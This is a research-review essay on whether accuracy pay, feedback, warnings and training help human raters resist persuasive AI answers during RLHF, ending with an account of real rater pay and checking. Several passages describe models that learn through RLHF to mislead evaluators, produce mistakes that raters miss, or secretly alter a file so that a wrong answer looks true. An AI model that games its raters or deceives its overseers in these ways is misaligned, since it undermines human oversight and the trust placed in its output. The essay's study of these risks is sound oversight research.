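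Accuracy pay, practice and screening together did not prevent the false positive rate on the reading task from rising by about 24 percentage points. They may have limited the rise, but the experiment had no comparison group of unscreened people on a flat fee to test this. The time limit probably also reduced the effect of the bonus, because a bonus doesn't give evaluators more time.

### A dispute about how the models were trained

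In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The reward model for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was right and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

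A model in that position can gain little from being more accurate, so training can only make it more persuasive. The critics reran one of the two reading set-ups with a newer model, some written reasoning before each answer, and the full passage for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the text missing from the original, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement.

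The programming task had milder flaws. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that evaluators found hard to read. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on that task.

In a longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original team replies that shortened text is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check every answer against a long text. They maintain that the deception was unintended.

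The reply's point about raters is reasonable, but a developer would normally try to give the model enough text to answer the question. The original results are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF increases persuasion. Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is plausible and say that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products.

The dispute matters less for whether professional conditions protect raters, because the critics object to how the model came to write its arguments, not to how people judged them. They did not repeat the human part of the study, in which screened evaluators who earned twice as much for a correct judgment accepted about two thirds of the model's wrong answers.

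### The mistakes that raters miss

RLHF creates a problem that experiments with fixed messages can't detect. Training discourages the mistakes that raters catch, because those earn low scores, but not the ones they miss, so the remaining mistakes are harder to catch than the original ones. Even if a bonus halves the number of wrong answers that raters accept in an experiment, a model trained on those raters' verdicts may learn to produce the kinds of wrong answers they still accept.

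The programming task shows how this can happen. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, many passed every test the evaluator wrote. One evaluator was certain that a program was correct after it passed four tests, although it passed only 26.8% of the full set. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a more extreme possibility, in which a model gives the answer a user wants and secretly changes a file to make that answer look true. The user sees only the answer and the altered file, so the model earns a high reward and training reinforces this behavior.

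In an invented example, half of a model's answers are right, a quarter contain an obvious mistake and a quarter contain a subtle one. Raters accept 80% of the right answers and 70% of the subtly wrong ones, whether they earn a flat fee or a bonus for accuracy. The bonus reduces only their acceptance of obviously wrong answers, from 30% to 10%. A simple form of model training then makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often raters accept it.

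| | Flat fee | Accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: right answers | 50% | 50% |
| Before training: wrong answers that raters accept | 50% | 40% |
| Before training: share of all answers that are wrong and accepted | 25% | 20% |
| After one round: right answers | 62% | 67% |
| After one round: wrong answers that raters accept | 58% | 63% |
| After one round: share of all answers that are wrong and accepted | 22% | 21% |

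Before training, the bonus lowers the false positive rate by ten percentage points. After one round of training, raters who receive the bonus have a higher false positive rate than those who don't, because most of the mistakes left for them to judge are subtle. An employer who had measured the bonus's benefit on the original answers would therefore greatly overestimate its benefit after training.

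But better ratings change what the model learns as well as which of its mistakes raters accept. In the same example, the model trained on the paid raters' verdicts gives more right answers, 67% compared with 62%, and fewer of its answers are both wrong and accepted. A higher false positive rate therefore doesn't mean that the bonus did harm, because it applies to fewer wrong answers.

In the example, the model eventually learns to give right answers because raters accept them more often (80%) than subtly wrong ones (70%). If raters preferred the subtle mistakes, perhaps because those came with more confident explanations, further training would make the mistakes more common until they replaced the right answers. A bonus that helped raters catch only obvious mistakes could not prevent this. The result also depends heavily on whether the model can give the right answer at all. A model that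 sees only the start of a passage seldom can, which may be why the rerun with complete passages had such different results.

To test a better reward, Wen and colleagues trained models for both tasks with one that depended on choosing the right answer about the passage or writing a program that passed every test. Evaluators then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. The models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so the model's arguments were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and their confidence was better calibrated.

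No employer could get this result just by paying raters more. The correctness reward came from reference answers and complete sets of tests, and a developer who has those for every question doesn't need raters to judge correctness. Raters are useful for questions without them, where their verdicts fall somewhere between the correctness reward and the flawed rewards. Accuracy pay would bring those verdicts closer to the correctness reward only if it helped raters catch subtle mistakes. In the emissions experiment, people missed most of the errors that took an understanding of the rules to catch, and the bonus made no meaningful difference to their accuracy.

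## Experiments on feedback, warnings and training

A bonus gives raters a reason to look for mistakes but doesn't show them which ones they are missing. Feedback on past errors, a warning about the source, or training in what to look for might help them see those mistakes. Few experiments have tested any of these against a persuasive AI. Most of the evidence comes from people who judge headlines, colleagues' work, suspicious emails or whether someone is lying.

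### When people can learn from their mistakes

Feedback is information about how well someone has done a task, such as the correct answer to a question they got wrong. It works best when it arrives quickly, because someone who has just accepted a false claim can go back to the sentence that convinced them and see what was wrong with it. Telling a rater in March that 12% of January's verdicts were wrong doesn't let them do this.

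Feedback also has to be accurate. Suppose a rater gets 80% of two-choice items right, the reference answers are right 90% of the time, and the two make errors independently. In 100 items, the feedback will mark 26 of the rater's verdicts as wrong, but 8 of those verdicts will be right, so nearly a third of the corrections will be wrong. The errors may also not be independent. If the people who wrote the reference answers were persuaded by the same bad argument as the rater, the feedback will mark the rater's mistake as correct.

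The practice items should resemble the items raters see at work. If nine in ten practice items are false, a rater can score 90% by rejecting everything, and may learn to do that. If all the mistakes are obvious, a high score will make the rater overconfident about subtle ones. Quiz takers who argued with Claude learned to resist some of its wrong answers without any feedback, but they probably learned this from questions they could already answer.

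When nobody knows the right answer, an employer can only tell raters how their verdicts compare with other people's. This feedback may make raters more consistent. But if most of them find the same wrong answer convincing, the few who don't will also learn to agree with the majority.

Expert feedback can still help with work that has no single right answer. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2012), Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues asked online workers to review six products they owned. Some received prompt feedback from an expert, others assessed their own reviews, and the rest got no immediate feedback. Expert feedback and self-assessment both led to better reviews and improvement over time, and workers with expert feedback also revised more. Since self-assessment helped too, part of the benefit may have come from thinking about what makes a good review. The study did not test resistance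 to persuasion, since nobody was trying to mislead the workers.

### Feedback after a misinformation game

Bad News is a free online game in which the player runs a fake news site and wins followers with six manipulation techniques, such as spreading conspiracy theories and impersonating people. Its designers compare it to a vaccine, because players see weak examples of misinformation that should help them resist stronger ones. Critics argued that it mostly made players more suspicious of all news. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, tested whether feedback would solve this problem.

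In their first experiment, 191 people rated the reliability of 12 Twitter posts, nine of which were misinformation. They then played the game and rated 12 new posts. A random half learned after each new post whether their rating was right and which technique, if any, the post used. A week later, everyone rated the original 12 posts again. Players who had received feedback lowered their ratings of misinformation by 0.56 standard deviations more than the other players did, and raised their ratings of real news by 1.03 more. They couldn't have memorised the answers, because the feedback was about different posts.

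But they might have just learned to give more extreme ratings. They received praise only for ratings near the correct end of the seven-point scale, and more extreme ratings can widen the gap between true and false items even if people are no better at telling them apart. A second experiment, which 312 British participants completed, tested the components separately. People who learned only whether they were right or wrong still improved, by 0.35 standard deviations on misinformation and 0.47 on real news. Showing people the ideal rating, which was always 1 or 7, roughly doubled the effect on misinformation but also encouraged extreme answers. Asking people to name the manipulation technique added nothing, and that group did not rate misinformation reliably lower than players without feedback.

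Leder and colleagues then added short feedback exercises to the live versions of Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square. If a player called a real headline misleading, Harmony Square warned them not to be too sceptical. These tests did not randomly assign feedback, because the researchers switched it on in some weeks and off in others. Leder and colleagues concluded that it improved discernment, mainly by helping players recognise real news. *Re-examining the bad news game* includes a signal detection analysis of three of the tests, shown here in standard deviations (also called d):

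| Version of Bad News | Change in discernment | Shift towards rejecting all headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 4, no feedback | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| Experiment 4, feedback | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Experiment 5, feedback | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Experiment 6, feedback | 0.19 | −0.10 |

By this measure, players with feedback became less suspicious than those without it, but their discernment improved only slightly. That is plausible, because the exercise gave players a reason to accept true stories, which the game itself never rewards, but its four headlines could hardly teach them much about the news.

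Practice with feedback doesn't necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports an experiment in which 282 Americans either practised this task with feedback, played the game Bad News, or did neither. Everyone then judged a new set of headlines, and the groups did not differ significantly in discernment.

### Warnings about the source

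An employer could also warn judges before they read anything. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans, each of whom held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants exchanged three messages with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold.

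Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. A second group also read about political donations or statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photo of him with a politician from that party. A third read only that AI systems can be biased and are not a definitive source of truth. The control group read nothing.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group and by 0.86 points among people who saw the strongest warning, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%). The shorter partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%, and the general notice about bias had no detectable effect.

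The strongest warning made people more resistant, but there is no sign that it made them more discerning. ChatGPT argued only for the expert view and was told not to invent evidence, so people who resisted it were more likely to stay wrong, judged against that view. In the control group, 34.4% gave up their misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those who got the strongest warning. In the transcripts, warned participants wrote more and argued back more, so they put more effort into the conversation but used it to defend a mistaken belief.

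The experiment could not measure discernment because it had no conversations in which ChatGPT argued for a misconception. Suppose that an AI moves people 1.2 points towards whatever it argues for, and that a warning reduces every shift by 28%. If the AI argues for the truth 80% of the time, people move an average of 0.72 points towards the truth without the warning and 0.52 with it. If it argues for the truth 20% of the time, they move an average of 0.72 points away from the truth without the warning and 0.52 with it. The warning reduces accuracy in the first case and improves it in the second, but it doesn't help people tell which case they are in.

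Some participants may also have been persuaded but reluctant to admit it after reading that ChatGPT was biased against their party. They had no accuracy bonus to discourage them from hiding a change of mind. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that the warning worked differently for people who said they knew more about the topic, as it might have if knowledge had helped them decide which arguments to resist.

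Most rating tasks have no rival party to warn about. Telling raters that an AI can make mistakes is closer to the general notice, which had no effect here. General warnings have had an effect elsewhere, but in a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues, a warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

### Whether inoculation games teach discernment

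That experiment is one reason Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argued that researchers should test training on both true and fake news. They reanalysed five studies of Bad News and another game, Go Viral!, and measured discernment by the area under the curve, where guessing scores 0.5.

In a 2020 study, 96 people played Bad News and 102 played Tetris. Discernment rose from 0.73 to 0.75 in the Bad News group and from 0.70 to 0.71 in the Tetris group, and neither change was statistically significant. But Bad News players became more inclined to reject posts of every kind (d = 0.47). The original researchers had analysed only the false posts, so this extra suspicion looked like evidence that the game worked.

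The first large study of the game, with 13,564 players in the reanalysis, had shown a small improvement, from 0.88 to 0.91 (d = 0.17). Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suspected that the choice of headlines explained the improvement. The true headlines were about Donald Trump's border wall and Brexit. Players already knew about both and were unlikely to doubt these headlines, however suspicious they became. They gave them the highest possible rating 60% of the time before or after the game, compared with about 10% for the more obscure true posts in the 2020 study.

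The strongest result in the game's favour came from 1,002 people in India, whose discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations. However, everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same new set afterwards, so the new set may just have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, varied which set came first, and found no significant change in discernment or suspicion. Its sample was large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.30, but not one of 0.10.

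Supporters can answer such criticism with the larger analysis by Simchon and colleagues, which found better discernment among 37,025 people without a general increase in suspicion. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the first Bad News study, also worked on this analysis. It is hard to dismiss because of its size, and a small average benefit would be hard to detect in experiments with about 100 players. The training probably improves discernment a little, at least in some versions. Whether it also makes people suspicious seems to depend on the exercise and the headlines.

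The benefit also fades, so a single course at the start of a rater's job may not be enough. KSL's *This psychological 'booster' could help people resist misinformation, new study finds* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people on why the effects of such training decline and how to maintain them.

### Giving raters a common standard

Training has a better record in performance appraisal, where managers or other raters score how well people do their jobs. Early courses warned raters about common errors, such as being too generous or giving someone the same score for every skill. Bernardin and Pence found in 1980 that such training could reduce those errors while making the ratings less accurate. Raters had learned to spread out their scores, whether or not the person's performance varied that much.

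Frame-of-reference training instead teaches raters to use a shared standard. Trainers define each skill that raters will score and describe what poor, average and excellent performance looks like. Raters then watch or read about examples, score them, and compare their scores with those of experts. Trainers explain why the scores differ, and the raters try again.

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal*, pooled earlier experiments and found that this training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations on average. An updated meta-analysis by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), *Rater Training Revisited*, found an improvement of 0.50 standard deviations. By that estimate, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters.

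The method meets many of the conditions for effective feedback, since raters get prompt corrections on examples that resemble the real task. It could help AI raters who disagree because they understand the instructions differently. For instance, a course with worked examples might have helped participants in the emissions experiment apply the definitions in their instructions.

The accuracy scores in this research measure closeness to expert ratings, so training can't correct the experts' mistakes. The examples also usually show someone doing a job rather than arguing for a high score. A rater who has learned what a good explanation looks like may even give more credit to a false answer that looks like one.

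### Detecting lies and phishing emails

In lie-detection studies, some speakers try to mislead the judge. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016), Hauch, Sporer and colleagues combined 30 experiments that compared trained and untrained judges. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, it improved the detection of lies by 0.42 but the recognition of truthful statements by only 0.06, which could be due to chance. Greater suspicion alone can't explain this result, because it would have made trained judges worse at recognising truthful statements.

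The most effective courses taught people to study the content of a statement. Courses on body language or tone of voice had only small effects, as did training that relied on feedback. This is encouraging for raters, who see only the text. But the signs that give away a human liar may not work for AI. A person inventing a story may struggle to supply convincing details, but a language model can produce them as easily for a false answer as for a true one, as it did with the invented statistics in the reading experiment.

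Training can also look much less useful outside the laboratory. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. Phishing emails are designed to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In most groups, employees who fell for a fake email saw one of several kinds of training, while a control group saw none.

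Trained employees fell for the later emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Recently completing the annual security course made no significant difference. The content of the email affected the results far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

One explanation is that few people engaged with the training, and most spent less than a minute on it. Hospital staff are also busy with other work when a phishing email arrives, whereas raters know they are supposed to look for errors. The experiment may therefore underestimate what a compulsory course could do for raters. It does show that an employer can't assume people have learned from a training page just because they were shown it.

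### Old mistakes and new ones

Psychologists use the term transfer for applying what one has learned to a new situation. Near transfer means recognising familiar kinds of error in new examples, and far transfer means recognising kinds of error that did not appear in the training.

Most of the successes above involve near transfer. Frame-of-reference trainees score new people on the same skills, and Leder and colleagues tested players on new posts that used the techniques from the game. Even near transfer can fail, as it did for the Americans who practised on one set of headlines and showed no advantage on another. The phishing emails were a harder test, because an employee who had learned to distrust password requests might still trust a message about holidays.

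People who rate AI output need training that carries over to unfamiliar kinds of mistakes (far transfer) more than most people do, because a model trained on their ratings tends to keep making the mistakes they miss. A course based on earlier mistakes would therefore cover a shrinking share of those that remain. An employer could update the examples, but only after someone had found the new mistakes.

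General habits, such as looking up a quotation or testing a program on unusual inputs, may transfer better than lists of errors because they can reveal many kinds of mistake. But none of these studies trained people on one kind of AI error and tested them on another, so there is little evidence on how well such habits transfer.

### Annotators who learn to label persuasion

Training could also teach raters to recognise persuasion on any subject. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, followed 25 people who labelled 1,021 AI-generated dialogues in which someone tried to influence a teenager. The annotators included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and teenagers. After a training session, each annotator checked the dialogues for 20 persuasion techniques, such as flattery or making a large request so that a smaller one seems reasonable,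 and marked those that appeared.

The annotators labelled 30 dialogues at the start, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again. By the end, they rated their own competence 0.57 standard deviations higher, reported more confidence in their answers, and took 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6.

The annotators' agreement with one another hardly changed, rising from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The increase was not statistically significant. Agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the psychologists and communication experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among everyone else. Many annotators also labeled the same dialogues differently the second time, with agreement between their own first and second sets of labels averaging only 0.44.

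Agreement is an imperfect measure of skill, because people can improve and still interpret a conversation differently. The experts did write fuller descriptions of the intentions and consequences they saw. When Markiewicz and colleagues gave a language model 30 labelled examples, it also did slightly better with labels from the final round, scoring 0.536 instead of 0.521. But the annotators had supplied the labels used to test the model, so the result shows that the later labels were more useful for predicting the group's other labels, not that they were more correct. Without reference answers, the study can't show how much of the annotators' new confidence was justified.

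Even if they had become much better at recognising persuasion, they might not have become harder to persuade, because they were looking for attempts to influence someone else. Raters also have to judge whether a claim is correct, and they can't settle that by checking for persuasive techniques. A flattering answer can contain sound medical advice, for example, and an answer with no obvious technique can be false. This may be why asking people to name the manipulation technique added nothing to Leder and colleagues' simpler feedback.

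People can also resist an argument without recognising a flaw in it. The Americans who read that ChatGPT was biased against their party resisted arguments that followed expert opinion. To judge better, raters need to recognise when an argument gives poor reasons for its conclusion and be willing to reject that argument.

### Experts who are told to verify

Raters can take one of these two steps without the other, as *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) found with 12 experts with teaching experience. The experts watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and explanation for each quality, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong and instructed them to verify its scores instead of copying them. The experts did not know that the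 researchers had planted errors, 26 of which were suitable for the analysis. Each planted score differed from the AI's original score by at least two points.

The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors by giving them an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. They also flagged 10% of the correct scores. Larger errors were easier to spot, but the experts still missed 45% of those that were four points off, the maximum possible.

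If we treat every unflagged score as accepted, the experts accepted 90% of the correct scores and 56% of the planted errors. This gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.7, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but were strongly biased towards accepting. With the same ability but no bias, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and wrongly flagged 29% of the correct scores. A stronger warning might have moved them closer to those rates.

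The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings when the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% when it was correct. They had already committed to a score, which may have made them less likely to take the AI's advice, whether good or bad. One video wrongly described DNA copying as happening during a stage of cell division. The AI detected the mistake, but none of the 12 experts had done so when scoring the video on their own, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge.

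On the scores that the researchers hadn't changed, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. Dong and colleagues had no group that scored the videos twice without the AI, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against averages of the experts' original scores.

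### AI help for paid fact-checkers

Raters who see the AI's view from the start may be easier to influence than experts who score an item first, because those experts already have a position to defend. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this at Google DeepMind with paid raters who checked sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. The raters completed a tutorial, had to pass a quiz that gave immediate feedback, and could search the web. Those with AI help also read several warnings that the AI might be wrong.

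The help came from another AI system that searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people. They focused on 280 sentences where the system was least confident. Its verdict was right for only 60.5% of these, compared with 67.3% for raters working alone.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
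|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is derived from the other figures in the row. When the system was wrong, seeing its reasoning and verdict lowered raters' accuracy by roughly 16 percentage points, despite the tutorial and the warnings. Showing only the quotations, which gave raters material to judge without a verdict, helped when the system was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues also found over-reliance when they showed the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. The verdict by itself had a smaller effect, which fell just short of statistical significance.

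Showing raters two opposing analyses, one for each verdict, avoided over-reliance but did not help when one of them was right. Overall accuracy was 64.9%. Raters had twice as much text to read as in any other version, so they may have ignored much of it.

The team also varied the payment, making this one of the few tests of whether accuracy pay protects raters from an AI's reasoning. Some groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong, a borderline significant improvement. But the bonus did not appear to reduce over-reliance on the AI. Seeing the AI's reasoning and wrong verdict cut the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 54% without the bonus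 and 67% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The test has two weaknesses. The groups with both AI help and a bonus took part a week after the others, and raters who got about 70% of the hardest sentences right may have thought they couldn't reach the 80% target, so a bonus for each correct answer might have worked better. Still, the pattern matches the invented example at the start, in which payment makes judges more accurate but doesn't change the effect of a misleading message.

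Practice did not stop the AI from misleading raters either. In a later round, when many raters had more experience of fact-checking, those without AI help got 74.1% of the same difficult sentences right. The quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. Seeing the system's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%, even though these raters were now much more accurate than the AI on the difficult sentences. People chose whether to return, so experience may not explain all of the improvement since the earlier round.

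## How professional raters are selected, paid and checked

Jain and colleagues reported how they trained, tested and paid their fact-checkers. The same information is much harder to find for ordinary raters, because AI developers usually hire them through contractors and confidentiality agreements discourage them from talking about their work. Most public evidence comes from a few research papers, leaked documents, and workers who speak to reporters or unions.

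### How OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) gives one of the fullest accounts of how a developer selected its raters, though it is now old. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI found contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and tested them first. Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or violent passages, and ranked several answers to the same request by quality. They also wrote their own answers to delicate requests, which researchers scored from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 for the written answers, but treated these as rough guides.

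None of these tests directly measured whether candidates could catch a false claim in a well-written answer. The ranking test came closest, but it scored candidates on how closely their rankings matched the researchers'. If the researchers had ranked a fluent but wrong answer highly, a candidate who spotted the mistake and ranked the answer low would have scored worse.

The instructions changed during the project, as researchers gave feedback and corrected confusing passages. When raters judged answers for training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. So even a rater who resisted persuasion and noticed a mistake in a training answer could follow the instructions and still prefer that answer.

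Raters gave each answer an overall score, answered yes-or-no questions about problems such as harmful advice, and then ranked four to nine answers to the same request. The reward model learned from every pair in the ranking. If a rater ranked nine answers and put a persuasive wrong one first, eight of the 36 pairs favoured that answer.

### What has changed since 2022

Ratings like these produced chatbots that sounded clever but still weren't reliable enough, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news feature. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code works. For other subjects, developers began paying professionals to write down what good work looks like. A worker the feature calls Katya joined several hundred people on a project for the data company Mercor. They wrote questions that users might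 ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

Writing criteria may offer some protection from persuasion, because the writer sets the standard before reading a model's answer. But a person or another model must still decide whether the answer meets the criteria. If one criterion is that the evidence supports the diagnosis, a persuasive wrong answer may appear to meet it. Forming their own explanation before reading an adviser's also did not help the investors in Barron and Fries's study.

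Many people still judge answers directly. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make sure the replies aren't too flattering. According to an internal document, the workforce on some OpenAI projects was more than 10,000. In her second job for Mercor, Katya similarly scored conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

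Developers also hire more specialists. Google's "super raters" needed a master's degree or a doctorate, and many were writers or teachers, according to a WIRED report quoted by Slashdot. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) reports that the platform Outlier has recruited journalists. On an OpenAI project called Stagecraft, 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers from many occupations earned at least $50 an hour to create realistic work tasks, according to beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says this workforce includes laid-off professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other jobs.

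Expertise helps only when raters judge subjects they know. A historian who checks a medical answer may rely on its explanation as much as any survey participant would. In 2023, Google's contract workers told Bloomberg that they had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise, according to OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*. Hiring more specialists should have reduced this problem, but developers don't publish how often they match raters to subjects.

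### Pay, training and time

Advertised pay varies widely. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For law, medicine and finance work open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour and the worst-paying $24.

Advertised hourly rates don't show what data workers earn, because many aren't paid while they wait for tasks. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. Their median wage was $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks. Dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond, so these figures may not represent the whole industry. The median wage is close to the $16 to $21 an hour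 that Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports for raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor.

Training seems uneven. Mercor asked Katya to attend an online introduction 45 minutes after she signed the contract for her second job, on a Sunday evening. The sociologist Antonio Casilli says in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* that workers mostly train themselves, in unpaid time. In the union's survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Raters who aren't paid for training have a reason to rush it, which may undo much of the benefit of a good course.

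An hourly wage pays the same for careful and careless verdicts, but it gives raters no direct reason to hurry, whereas time targets do. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report about GlobalLogic in which one rater's limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time, the rater had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, and sometimes more. Most people take about two minutes to read 500 words. If the response makes 20 checkable claims, the remaining 13 minutes allow 39 seconds for each.

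More than half of the surveyed workers who had target times said the times were often too short to do a task accurately. Some deadlines in the documents that Bloomberg saw in 2023 were three minutes, the same limit that Wen and colleagues used in their reading task. A rater in a hurry can check only the claims that look doubtful, so they may miss a false claim that is persuasive.

Pay per task also puts pressure on raters to work quickly, even without a deadline. A rater who earns $4 per task makes $16 an hour by spending 15 minutes on each, and $32 by spending half as long. Most published pay figures are hourly, so it is unclear how common per-task pay is among today's raters.

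### How employers check the work

Standard ways to check raters include having an expert judge some of the same items, comparing raters with one another, and hiding items with known answers among the real ones. Developers rarely disclose which of these they use or how many items they check.

The documents Cox obtained show that OpenAI's contractors employ reviewers to check other people's work. For Stagecraft, the contractor reviewed each submission twice and OpenAI reviewed it a third time, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). If three reviewers each miss 30% of mistakes, fewer than 3% get past all of them when their errors are independent, but the second and third reviews catch nothing extra when all three reviewers find the same mistakes convincing.

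Reviewers also look for raters who secretly use AI. One contractor told Cox that this was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP", and Mercor confirmed that it removes people for it immediately. Signs include repetitive wording and very fast work. Reviewers must not say what made them suspicious, because that would help raters hide their AI use. As a result, a rater under suspicion gets no information that could improve their judgment.

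Wen and colleagues dismissed inaccurate evaluators after a practice round, but companies don't publish their accuracy cut-offs or say how many people they dismiss for inaccuracy. Workers in the union's survey complained about unclear evaluation metrics and losing access to work. Raters can also lose work when a project ends or a contractor cuts staff. Katya's first project paused suddenly two days after she joined it, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. Google's contractor laid off about 200 people in September 2025. The threat of losing work encourages accuracy only if raters believe that accuracy will help them keep it.

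The purpose of a rating may also be secret. Mercor never told Katya whose model the work was for. Google told the Guardian that its raters' scores help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Yet documents that WIRED saw suggested that GlobalLogic was using ratings to train an automated rater, which could influence a model. Google doesn't publish the number of its contract raters, but there are up to 12,000 according to an estimate in The Nation (2025).

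Judging by public information, raters have clear reasons to follow instructions, meet time targets, satisfy reviewers and avoid looking as if they used AI. A correct verdict helps them to the extent that reviewers recognise it as correct. Direct bonuses for accuracy are much better documented in experiments than in ordinary rating jobs.

### Careful raters can share a mistake

Employers might hope to solve the problem by making raters more careful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, offer a model that shows what this would achieve. A rater compares answers A and B. With probability η (the Greek letter eta), the rater treats the item carefully, and otherwise flips a coin. If p is the share of careful raters who prefer A, the chance that this rater chooses A is

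ηp + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(p − ½).

Suppose that A is right and 80% of careful raters prefer it. Raters who are careful half the time choose it 65% of the time, and raters who are always careful choose it 80% of the time. Now suppose that A is wrong but persuades 60% of careful raters. Raising η from 0.5 to 1 increases its share of the votes from 55% to 60%. The formula for reward models given earlier turns these shares into the lead that A would get in the reward score:

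| Answer A | Votes for A, η = 0.5 | Votes for A, η = 1 | Lead in reward score, η = 0.5 | Lead in reward score, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and preferred by 80% of careful raters | 65% | 80% | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| Wrong, but preferred by 60% of careful raters | 55% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.41 |

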